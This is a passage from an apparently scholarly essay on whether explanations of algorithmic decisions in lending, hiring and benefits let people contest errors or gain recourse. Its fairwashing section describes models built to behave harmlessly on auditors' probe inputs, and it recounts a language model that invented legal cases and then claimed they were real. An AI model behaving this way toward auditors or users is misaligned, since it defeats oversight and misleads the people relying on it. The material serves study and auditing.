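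Job seekers were 12.8 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered a "meaningful explanation", 15.6 points more likely if it offered an appeal, and 6.8 points more likely if it had a bias audit. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the likelihood by 28.5 points. Although job seekers cared a good deal about errors, they did not value explanations, appeals or audits more in systems that made more errors. The effect of each safeguard differed by less than five percentage points between the lowest and highest error rates, and Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences that small as negligible.

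This is decent evidence that the job seekers wanted an explanation and weren't just responding to a soothing letter, since they were choosing in advance and had no rejection to be soothed about. The result for appeals is more striking, because appeals are meant to reverse mistakes, which explanations alone don't do. Wang and colleagues add that applicants may have doubted whether appeals would work in a system that made so many errors, or may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system performed better than its stated error rate suggested. In an earlier survey experiment they cite, which points slightly the other way, people wanted to be able to interpret AI decisions at every level of accuracy but thought it less important when accuracy was high.

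Respect and sedation can occur together, however, because respect concerns why people value an explanation and sedation concerns what they fail to do after getting one. A court could treat a litigant with perfect respect, and she could go home satisfied and never bring an appeal that she would have won. The experiment on having a say too late is troubling for this reason, since participants felt better about a process they could not affect. They had received something of value on the relational view of procedural justice, but little or nothing on an error-correcting view.

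Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld concluded in 1996 that fair procedures affect people's reactions most when the outcome is unfavourable. A respectful explanation therefore has its greatest effect on people who have just lost. This adds to the worry, because they are the only ones with a reason to appeal and so most need to stay alert to mistakes.

It also matters whether anyone has shown the applicant respect. When an official tells a mother that the centres she chose are full, that specific reason is evidence that somebody looked at her application. Software can give equally specific reasons to 10,000 families without anyone looking at their applications. Yet in the German experiment, specific reasons raised ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of officials' decisions. This could be because automated decisions started with lower ratings and had more room to improve. But people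 may also be crediting software with attention that nobody gave their applications.

### What people say they would do

Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented cases. The Dublin participants imagined a ruling and said how likely they were to appeal it. The German participants read letters addressed to other people, and no one actually lost a daycare place. Wang and colleagues point out that their job seekers gave up nothing for the features they chose, whereas real appeals take time and effort and may fail. A fall from 5.26 to 4.33 on a scale of intentions doesn't show how many appeals people would make.

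The direction of the error is hard to guess. Someone who has lost a real case has a strong motive to read the court's reasons closely and knows facts that no experimenter could supply, which should make explanations more useful for catching mistakes. But if she is also tired and short of money, a plausible explanation may be enough to make her drop the matter.

People's behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what they accept. Wang and colleagues asked job seekers whether AI hiring was legitimate and whether they would apply to employers that used it. The average rating was 2.85 out of 5 for legitimacy and 3.24 for intention to apply, and about 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. People who need a job may put up with a process they consider unfair, and refused borrowers may do the same. A low number of complaints could therefore mean that people are persuaded, that they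 are resigned, or that the system is sound.

A bank could run a better test on real decisions without deliberately making any wrong ones. It would send explanations to a random half of the applicants it refused and a bare refusal to the rest. Once the time for appeals had passed, it would check a large random sample of the files against original records to find which refusals were wrong. The bank could then compare how often wrongly refused applicants appealed with and without an explanation, and do the same for those it had rightly refused. It would offer loans to the people it should have accepted.

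## Whether a decision subject can use an explanation to overturn a wrong decision

Even if an explanation prompts a wrongly refused applicant to appeal, she still has to convince the institution that it made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that she can't do this with attributions, counterfactuals or rules, even when they are faithful and she reads them intelligently. To see why, we can separate three decisions that Anna's bank could make about her.

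### Three decisions about one applicant

Let *y* be 1 if Anna would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision is to lend if she would repay:

*d*\* = *y*

"Normative" refers here to the bank's own aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not that aim is morally sound. The epistemically correct decision is to lend if her true probability of repaying, *p*(*x*), is above the bank's minimum, τ:

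*d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The actual decision depends on the bank's model *p̂* and on the details in its file, *x̃*:

*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, and 0 otherwise

A bank might refuse a loan to a man whose finances all point to default, but who would have won the lottery and repaid it. The refusal is epistemically correct because it fits the evidence, but normatively wrong because he would have repaid. Nothing he could have shown the bank at the time would have proved the mistake.

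Freiesleben and colleagues rank four complaints by how strong a case they make for reversing a decision, with the strongest at the top:

| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the outcome | The bank refused Anna, who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what the true details warrant | Anna's true chance of repaying is above the bank's minimum |
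| Somewhere contestability | The decision about someone with similar details is epistemically wrong | The bank lends to a near-twin of Anna whom it should refuse |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimate for someone with similar details is off | The bank puts a near-twin's chance at 80% when it is 70% |

If Anna's file is accurate, an epistemically wrong decision about her counts as a wrong decision in her neighbourhood, and every wrong decision involves a wrong estimate. The reverse doesn't hold. A wrong estimate for a near-twin may not change anyone's decision, and Anna's refusal may be correct even if the decision about the near-twin is wrong.

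### Why a strange explanation proves little about one's own case

Selbst and Barocas hoped that people could spot bad decisions by comparing explanations with what they know about the world. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on German credit records, using a large decision tree. One explanation showed that the tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. Another, produced by LIME, gave the size of the loan a positive weight, meaning that asking for more money counted in the applicant's favour. The tree was a poor model. It was right about 68% of the time, while accepting everybody would have been right 70% of the time. Still, an applicant who saw either explanation would have good reason to think that something had gone wrong.

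An explanation of a refusal doesn't establish that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with a constructed case in which a single number between 0 and 1 describes each applicant and equals their true chance of repaying. The bank should lend to applicants above 0.5, but its model estimates the chance of repaying incorrectly. It doubles the number for applicants below 0.5 and subtracts the doubled number from 2 for everyone else, so the estimate rises to 1 at 0.5 and then falls. The bank lends when the estimate is above 0.5, which means it lends to everyone between 0.25 and 0.75.

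| Applicant's true chance | Model's estimate | Actual decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Lend | Refuse |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | Lend | Refuse |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Lend | Lend |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Lend | Lend |

Two applicants count as similar here if they are less than 0.1 apart. The applicant at 0.20 receives the counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan at 0.26. (The original example uses 0.25, where the estimate is exactly 0.5 and the bank would refuse.) She objects, correctly, that people this similar should get the same decision. But the correct decision for both is a refusal, so the bank could accept her argument and refuse the applicant at 0.26 as well.

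LIME gives even weaker evidence. Around 0.60, the model's estimate falls as the true chance rises, which contradicts the sound intuition that better applicants should score higher. Most nearby estimates are wrong, but every decision within 0.1 of this applicant is correct.

Anchors, which produces rules, fails in a similar way. For the applicant at 0.55, it could produce the true rule that the bank lends to anyone between 0.25 and 0.75. This rule conflicts with a sound reason for refusing people, a chance below 0.5. The conflict exposes a real mistake at 0.49, but the applicant at 0.55 still deserved the loan.

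All three methods describe how the model's output changes for inputs close to a person's, not her true chance of repaying. Intuitions about how similar people should compare cannot establish that chance either.

Freiesleben and colleagues call nearby errors a very weak signal because most models have them. Some counterfactuals are a stronger signal than that. If two similar people should get the same decision and don't, exactly one decision is wrong, and it could easily be the refusal. But it is hard to know whether they should get the same decision. Any cutoff separates people who are almost identical, so an applicant who scores 59.5 at Anna's bank can always find a similar applicant with 60, even if the bank has made no mistake. The German counterfactual is more suspicious because it also goes in the wrong direction.

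### Evidence that should reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can give a bank reason, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The simplest is an incorrect feature value, such as Anna's false entry. Files may also contain duplicate entries, outdated jobs or the court records of someone with the same name. If the model is otherwise sound and the corrected details would lead to a different decision, the original decision was epistemically wrong. The bank can hardly object that its model is unreliable, since it relied on the model to refuse her.

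Anna would need to see the data the bank used. Freiesleben and colleagues would also give her "what-if" access, so she could enter a limited number of alternative details and see the result. She would enter zero missed payments and get 62. She would still have to prove that the missed payment wasn't hers, perhaps with a statement from the original lender.

Models the bank could have used provide another kind of evidence. As Rudin points out, many different models can predict repayment about equally well, but they may disagree about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. A rival formula might start from 63 points, add a quarter of a point per £1,000 of income and one and a half per year in the job, and subtract one point per £1,000 of debt and eight per missed payment. It would give the average applicant 67, as the bank's does, but it would give Anna 61 even with the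 false entry, so she would get the loan. If both formulas had predicted past customers' repayments equally well, the bank would have no reason, based on its data, to prefer the one that refused her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) relates this problem to what Emily Black and colleagues called a "crisis of justifiability". None of the four explanations Anna might receive would reveal the problem, because each describes only the model the bank chose.

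Freiesleben and colleagues use the disagreement between models to calculate the minimum chance that a model is wrong about someone. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only details such as the random starting values, and 30 of them would approve Anna's loan. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

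The figure describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular refusal was wrong. It also doesn't show whether most of the models would accept or refuse Anna. If 95 of the 100 models would lend to her and the bank happened to pick one of the other five, the guaranteed minimum would be only 5%, although her complaint would be much stronger. She should therefore ask what share of the models would have accepted her.

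*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes the related point that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. Multiplicity therefore seems a better reason for sending Anna's case to a loan officer than for approving her loan automatically. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. They would retrain the model several times to calculate a "conflict ratio" for each person, and give it to the organisation using the system so that staff know which outputs to distrust. Under their proposal the bank would see the ratio, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues want Anna to see it too.

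How many people this would help depends on how much good models disagree in practice. Singh and Castillo studied a system that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend (*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, 2026). Using records of more than 17,500 releases, they found many similarly accurate models, which agreed about individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case. All the models were simple scoring formulas in which progress in rehabilitation could only lower the estimated risk, so a more varied set might have disagreed more.

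For the remaining disagreements, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. A bank that did the same would lend to Anna if any one of its equally accurate models approved her. With enough models, however, this could amount to lowering the cutoff for every applicant near it.

The last kind is overruling evidence, which concerns facts that are not among the model's inputs. Suppose now that the missed payment really was Anna's, so 56 is the correct score. She took on her £12,000 of debt to train as a nurse, and she has a signed contract for a job that starts next month. She can accept that the bank judged her four details correctly and still argue that it would decide differently if it knew about the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues compare her to a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. They appeal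 to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence.

They also offer a proof that basing decisions on more evidence does not increase the average error rate. As stated, the proof works only if the threshold is 50%. Suppose a bank lends only to people with more than a 90% chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each seem to have a 91% chance. It lends to all of them, and about nine default. Further evidence then divides them into 50 people with a 99% chance and 50 with an 83% chance. The bank refuses the second group, and about 42 of its 100 decisions are now wrong, nearly all of them refusals of people who would have repaid. The principle does hold if we count costs instead of errors. A 90% threshold makes sense if one default costs as much as turning away nine good borrowers. If turning away one good borrower counts as 1, the further evidence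 cuts the cost of the bank's mistakes from 81 to 46. More evidence therefore improves decisions by the bank's standards, but not necessarily for applicants.

In practice, the bank has no model that estimates how much a nursing contract raises the chance of repayment, so Anna has to argue the point and the bank has to be willing to listen. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that it is, since a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. They leave open what should happen when the two sides' interests conflict, and they set aside ethical objections to the bank's standards, such as a complaint that its data reflect past discrimination.

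### Which mistakes a counterfactual can expose

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) require an explanation to give only enough information to trigger a review of a decision, not enough to overturn it. They find that counterfactuals often fail to meet even this lower standard, for reasons that depend on what went wrong.

An explanation is most useful for overturning a decision when it directly reveals discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be all the evidence a rejected candidate needs. In other cases, the candidate needs more. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was the subject of a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. A counterfactual could establish that he would have got an interview with a better test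 result, but he would still need to show that his illness had lowered the result and had little bearing on the work.

The candidate also has to receive the right counterfactual. Changing only their race or only their sex might make no difference, while changing both would get them the interview. With ten characteristics that an employer should ignore, each with two possible values, there are 1,023 alternative versions of the candidate to check.

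Software that generates counterfactuals for recourse is unlikely to include any that show discrimination. Recourse requires features that people can change, such as debt, while evidence of discrimination usually involves features that they can't, such as race or age. Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes.

Sometimes a model is accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would have been at lower risk if he were not vegan. This pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The explanation gives him grounds to object, provided he knows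 how diet, iron, fatigue and his illness are connected.

Counterfactuals are least efficient at revealing errors in data or calculation. In another invented case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records show that her debts are too high relative to her income. This might be wrong because a clerk mistyped a number, the record is old, or the software miscalculated the ratio. She would discover the error if the bank told her what ratio she needed and she worked out that hers was already lower. If it told her to find a bigger deposit instead, she would learn nothing about the error. Huang and Grote think the bank should show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct. This would reveal a faulty calculation only if the records included the ratio as well as the debts and income used to calculate it.

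Huang and Grote would fix this by letting decision subjects choose the questions. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better test score, then ask about his race. He could ignore the fact that a PhD would also have got him the job. People often don't know which of their circumstances matter, so Huang and Grote would also provide case workers who understand the law, the subject and the model. A case worker who heard about Behm's illness might suggest asking about the personality test.

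This would cost money, and the number of questions would have to be limited because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Applicants could also use what they learned to game the system, and the well-off would probably do so most successfully. Huang and Grote do not say how large a drawback is acceptable, but they point out that the alternatives, such as leaving safety to independent experts, have drawbacks too, because they take away the individual's part in the process.

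The repair is almost the same as the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. Anna would type the same thing into the same form in both cases, although one paper presents this as a better way of using counterfactual explanations and the other as a step beyond explainable AI.

### What a clue is worth

Defenders of explanations can accept the formal results but argue that the standard is wrong, because few people expect a feature attribution to prove that a refusal was wrong. Anna can use one to work out which record to check, and the original lender's reply then provides the proof. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves accept that nearby errors may be a starting point for contesting a decision.

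This reply is strongest when the person knows something the institution doesn't. To find 20 false entries among 1,000 recorded missed payments, an auditor would have to write to the lenders about all 1,000. If the bank told each customer that a missed payment had counted against them, the 20 would immediately know that their entries were false, and the other 980 would know that theirs were correct. By explaining its decisions, the bank can use what its customers know with very little effort.

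When a file contains only four entries, showing people the whole file would help them find mistakes just as much as an explanation would. With 130 entries, as in COMPAS, an explanation would help people decide which to check first. It could also mislead them, since the false entry might not be among the factors it listed. An institution that wanted people to find mistakes would therefore supply both the file and the explanation.

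The reply is much weaker for multiplicity and overruling evidence. Nothing in an attribution would lead Anna to suspect that an equally good model would have accepted her. By showing that debt mattered, the attribution might prompt her to mention her nursing contract, but whether that helped would depend on how much discretion the loan officer had. Somebody also has to follow up the clues, and people's rights to demand the records and a proper review are a separate, legal question.

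### True reasons that lead to another refusal

People who accept a decision and want recourse have a different problem, because a true explanation can still be bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. One rule excludes families with net assets above $100,000, and another excludes families who own a suitable home. Both apply to this family. A language model with access to the rules and the application explained only that the family's assets were too high. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the agency would still refuse the application because of the home.

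Anna's bank adds up points, so one large enough improvement can make up for everything else. Under other rules, each ground for refusal is enough by itself. An explanation then gives recourse only if it mentions at least one changeable fact from each ground. If the grounds have no facts in common, an explanation that names only one ground never gives recourse.

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs that could calculate exactly which changes would reverse a refusal. Three sets covered American benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid), and four controlled access to computer systems. The test used 420 refusals, 60 from each set, half with a single ground and half with several. Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could get the request approved without altering what the person had asked for.

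On the refusals with several grounds, the 11 smallest models passed between 23% and 70% of the time, four larger models that anyone can download passed between 44% and 97%, and the five leading commercial models passed between 92% and 99%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at the top. When there were four or more separate grounds, the commercial models' average dropped to 84% and the small models' to 12%. An agency that ran a small model on its own computers to protect claimants' data could therefore send out a lot of useless advice.

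Checking whether the explanations were true did not reliably show whether acting on them would work. Of the explanations that stated at least one ground correctly and in full, 37% would have left the person with another refusal. Three language-model judges scored 84% to 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but those scores barely distinguished explanations that would work from those that would not. When asked instead whether acting on an explanation would work, one judge, GPT-6 Luna, rated a working explanation above a failing one about 97% of the time.

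Asking a model to name every rule behind the refusal raised the pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 downloadable models with the most room to improve. Telling models to say exactly what the person should change made almost no difference in the three models tested.

An explanation could also pass the test by including the right facts but no advice on what to do about them. Arunkumar V therefore reran the rules with exactly the changes recommended in those three models' explanations, and only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval.

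Better advice can't help some people. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of refusals with several grounds depended on at least one fact that the applicant could not reasonably change, such as citizenship. These are shares of all possible combinations of facts, not of real applicants, so they don't show how common the problem is. The useful explanation for these people would be that no change will help, but the study did not measure whether the models' explanations included this.

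### Advice that stops working

Advice can also be correct on the day the bank gives it and fail later, most simply because it takes time to follow. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen even if the model stays the same, because the person's circumstances keep changing. Suppose Anna spends a year paying off £2,000, while interest adds £1,500 to the rest of her debt. She now owes £11,500 and has been in her job for eight years. The same formula gives her 58, and the bank refuses her again.

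Banks also retrain their models, sometimes because applicants have acted on earlier advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A rejected candidate could raise her chances by taking the degree, which would teach her to program better, or by installing a tool that posts trivial updates every day. If many candidates install the tool, activity on GitHub stops indicating skill. The next version of the model then gives it no weight, so it no longer helps the candidates who followed advice to increase it.

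An applicant can change a cause of the outcome or only a sign of it. Anna could pay off her £2,000 debt from her salary, which would leave her with less to repay each month. If she instead borrowed the money informally from her brother, her file would improve but she would be no safer as a borrower. If thousands of applicants borrowed informally in this way, recorded debt would predict default less well, and the bank's next model would put less weight on it.

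König and colleagues tested several kinds of advice in simulations. In one based on real data about college grades, the acceptance rate among people who had followed counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% once the model had learned from their data. Among people who had followed advice to change only causes, the acceptance rate stayed the same in every simulation. The researchers had deliberately made signs easier to change than causes, so counterfactuals always recommended changing the signs. The drop may be smaller where causes are easier to change. They also proved that changing a cause isn't always safe. For example, if the candidates who go on to earn degrees are the less independent ones, a degree may become a worse indicator of ability.

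Researchers have tried to make advice last longer by building in a margin of safety. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for changes that would lead to approval under a range of equally accurate models, so that the advice still works if the bank replaces one of them with another. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) notes that advice designed to withstand model changes can require considerably more from the applicant. Anna might have to pay off £4,000 in case the bank changed its formula, when £2,000 would have been enough if it didn't.

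A promise to lend to anyone who made the recommended change within six months would put more of this risk on the bank, which decides when to retrain the model. It would also give the bank a reason to recommend only changes that make people more likely to repay, as König and colleagues advise, since it would lose money on people who improved their file without becoming more likely to repay.

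## Whether an institution can choose the explanation that suits it

The attribution table that would have alerted Anna to the missed payment compares her with the average applicant. Her bank could just as reasonably compare her with people who have a similar credit history, such as all applicants with exactly one missed payment. Suppose those people earn £34,000 on average, owe £11,000 and have held their jobs for five years. Their average score is 58, and the contributions change:

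| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants who have one missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | −6 | −2 |
| Income | −4 | −2 |
| Missed payments | −3 | 0 |
| Years in job | +2 | +2 |
| Total | −11 | −2 |

Both comparisons are correct, and both lead to Anna's score of 56. But when everyone in the comparison has a missed payment, the explanation doesn't show Anna's as lowering her score, so she has no reason to ask about it. The bank might choose this comparison because comparing her with similar people seems fairer or because it leads to fewer complaints, and the letter would be the same in either case.

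### Many true explanations of one refusal

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, identify four choices that shape an explanation: the method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data, such as the group with which the bank compares Anna. They applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction about one person's income. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of twelve inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the most to the ninth. Changing the model can affect the explanation as much as changing the method. Two models agreed on 94% of predictions from a set of diabetes records, yet SHAP could explain them quite differently even for a patient on whom they agreed.

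Counterfactuals give an institution even more explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a set of German credit records with 20 inputs.

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a woman called Alice whose lender refuses her a loan. The lender tells her that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. The lender never mentions that she would also have got the loan the first time if she had been a man.

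The lender had said that it preferred explanations with the fewest changes. Changing Alice's gender is one change and the advice it sent her contains two, so it broke its own rule. Hinns and colleagues call this cherry-picking. But a lender that looks at the possible explanations before announcing its rule can avoid breaking it. In another of their examples, a woman of 30 earns €25,000 in a temporary job, and a lender could tell her either of these things:

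| She would have got the loan if she had been... | Changes | Distance from her real details |
|---|---|---|
| a man earning €28,000 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 31, with a permanent job and €26,000 a year | 3 | 1.025 |

A lender that chooses the explanation with the fewest changes has to mention gender, while one that chooses by the smallest overall distance can send her the advice about her job. Both rules are standard, and an outsider who is told only the rule and the explanation will find that the explanation follows the rule.

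### When the bank and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. Engineers looking for a fault in their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan may want an explanation that the applicant can't use against it, but she needs an accurate one, whether to contest the decision or to improve her chances next time. With a complicated model, there is no single true reason to check the bank's explanation against. The bank can choose from many plausible explanations, and nobody can show that it should have chosen another.

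A colleague who often explains her decisions has some incentive to be honest, because people will stop trusting her if her explanations keep turning out wrong. A refused applicant, however, usually gets one explanation and can't test it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for achieving the law's aims in adversarial settings, although they remain useful for debugging and research.

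This argument seems right about discrimination, which a bank has good reason to hide, but it is less convincing about mistakes in the data. Anna's bank would profit from lending to her if she repaid, so it has some interest in finding the false entry, at least if checking is cheap.

Some explanations can still be better than others, even though there is no single true reason. It is a fact about the lender's model that Alice would have got the loan if she were a man. The lender chooses only which facts to disclose, and a rule could limit that choice.

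Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to readable models, but they knew of no research that had tested such models in an adversarial setting. Anna's two columns suggest that readability alone is not enough to stop an institution from choosing the explanation that suits it. Her bank's formula is very simple, but the bank can still make the missed payment disappear from an attribution unless it sends her the formula.

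### Fair-looking explanations of unfair models

The explanations so far have all been true, but an institution could also present an unfair model as a fair one. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. To show that this is possible, they started with an unfair model and searched for a short list of rules that imitated its decisions. The search worked much like Rudin's, but it also penalised differences in how the rules treated two groups. On American records about income and reoffending, it found rules that closely matched the original model's decisions and looked considerably less unfair.

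A set of rules can imitate a model closely and still hide its unfairness. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. A set of rules that refuses 50 of those men and approves 50 more women agrees with the model in 90% of cases, but approves half of each group. An auditor who saw only the rules would not see that the model approves men more often.

LIME and SHAP often explain a decision by testing the model on altered copies of the case, and many of these copies look unlike any real person's record. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely on race or gender when given real people's records but behaved harmlessly on the copies. Both methods therefore produced innocuous explanations.

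Later work has mostly made the problem look harder. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that fairwashed rules could still rationalise a model's decisions about new people, and that they carried over to other models. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that researchers have since proved that fairwashing remains possible even when outsiders can see a model's predictions, if auditors rely on post-hoc explanations.

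*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated Slack and colleagues' attack and tested a measure of explanation quality called AXE, which always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. A measure like this could help to catch false explanations, but it would not help in a case like Alice's, where the explanation was true.

These experiments show what institutions could do, but not whether any bank has done it or how often it happens, because the researchers built the unfair models themselves and tested them on public data. An innocent choice can have the same effect as a dishonest one. An engineer who wanted to give Alice useful advice would leave gender out of the search, just as Anna's bank might leave out past payments.

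### What one explanation reveals about a model

Even a well-intentioned bank may be telling people less than they think. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) revised their 2025 result on what someone can safely conclude about a model's other outputs from an explanation of one output.

Suppose Anna knows only what type of model her bank uses. Her score rules out every model of that type that would have scored her differently, and the explanation of her score may rule out more. Günther and colleagues draw a random sample of other applicants and ask which combinations of scores the remaining models could give them. They call the explanation informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which it leaves fewer possible combinations than her score alone.

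Whether an institution can choose the explanation that suits it depends on how complicated its model might be. A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. With no limit on the number of questions, a tree can single out any exact combination of characteristics. It could accept Anna with debts of exactly £10,000, refuse her with £9,900, and give any sample of other applicants any scores at all. The counterfactual about her debt is then true but uninformative. Günther and colleagues proved similar results for SHAP and for rules with exceptions.

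This changes if the tree can ask at most three questions in a row, because it then sorts people into no more than eight groups, each with one score. Anna's score takes up one group, which leaves seven for other people. The counterfactual can take up another, which leaves six. That rules out some combinations of scores, so Anna has learned something from the counterfactual.

Collecting more letters does not solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. There are two exceptions. If a counterfactual is the closest one possible, Anna knows that the bank would also refuse anyone whose details are closer to hers than the counterfactual is. A rule that always holds tells her the result for everyone it covers. But most software searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

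This standard is demanding because it covers only what Anna can know for certain without assuming that the model is reasonably well behaved. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that are only very probable to future research, and they don't consider explanations useless. Their proofs cover only models that work on tables of data. Anna can also still recognise a false entry, because that is a fact about her file and not about how the model treats other people. The result matters more for recourse. If she pays off £3,000 instead of £2,000, she will naturally assume she is even safer, but the explanation alone does not guarantee it.

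### Explanations written by language models

A lender could also let a language model decide and then ask it why. Sarkar (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the model then generates new text to suit the request, without any record of the calculation behind its earlier answer. Sarkar calls these statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. In one example, New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was in well-known legal databases.

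Sarkar's argument shows that the stated reason is not guaranteed to match the real one, but it leaves open that the two sometimes match. A model that reads the same file again may well name the factor that mattered, and anyone who can run the model can test this by changing that factor and seeing whether the decision changes. The evidence Sarkar cites is mixed. One study found models' own explanations about as good as LIME's, while several others found that models misreported the reasons for their outputs.

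In 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues tested an easier task, in which language models only had to put into words the attributions that software had already calculated. The best model made few mistakes, but that does not show whether a model can report the reasons for its own decision. A lender that wants to use a language model would therefore do better to have it put a computed explanation into words than to have it explain its own decision.

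Readers can't tell from a fluent letter which of these the lender has done. The letter may also be hard to resist, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) found AI systems reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. A persuasive letter need not contain anything false; the irrelevant charts in the bar exam experiment didn't.

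### Requiring faithful explanations

Requiring explanations to be faithful to the model may still leave an institution room to choose among them. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. American lenders must already give refused applicants the principal reasons for a decision, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that those reasons have to reflect the model accurately.

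One test, sufficiency, asks how close the model comes to its original output when it has only the factors that the explanation names. Another, comprehensiveness, asks how far the output moves when those factors are missing. Imagine a lender whose model treats debt as dangerous mainly when income is low:

| What the model knows about Anna | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|
| Everything | 90% |
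| Only the missed payment | 50% |
| Only the debt | 20% |
| Everything except the missed payment | 80% |
| Everything except the debt | 50% |

The missed payment is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it alone gets the estimate closer to 90%. The debt is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the estimate by 40 points, while removing the missed payment lowers it by only 10. A lender that didn't want questions about its records could adopt comprehensiveness and name the debt. Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of a notice can narrow the choice of test. If the purpose is to help people find errors, a lender should at least not be free to choose the test that hides them.

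### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls for institutions to state what people can and can't conclude from an explanation. Its sample card, based on German credit records, tells an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger amount, provided she does not open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might.

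There is a proof that a counterfactual becomes informative once the institution reports a region around it in which the result stays the same. The size of the region matters because advice that fails after a tiny change is of little use, and reporting the region would reveal such advice.

Anna's card might say that she would get the loan with debts of £10,000 or less, as long as she earned at least £30,000, stayed in her job and had no more than one missed payment. The last condition would alert her to the false entry, which the counterfactual on its own did not reveal.

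But the lender still writes the card and picks the counterfactual. Alice's lender could explain carefully and accurately when the advice about her income holds and never mention gender. Each explanation method and use also needs its own card design, and Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether cards reduce misunderstandings.

### Auditors and rules fixed in advance

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the institution's explanations and test the decisions directly. An auditor could take 10,000 applications, change only the gender on each and count how many decisions changed. This would expose Alice's lender whatever explanation it had given her. The auditor would also need to compare decisions about real men and women, because Slack and colleagues' models behaved differently on artificial records. Companies may resist giving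 access to their models by claiming trade secrets. Anna can't run the model, so she would still need an explanation.

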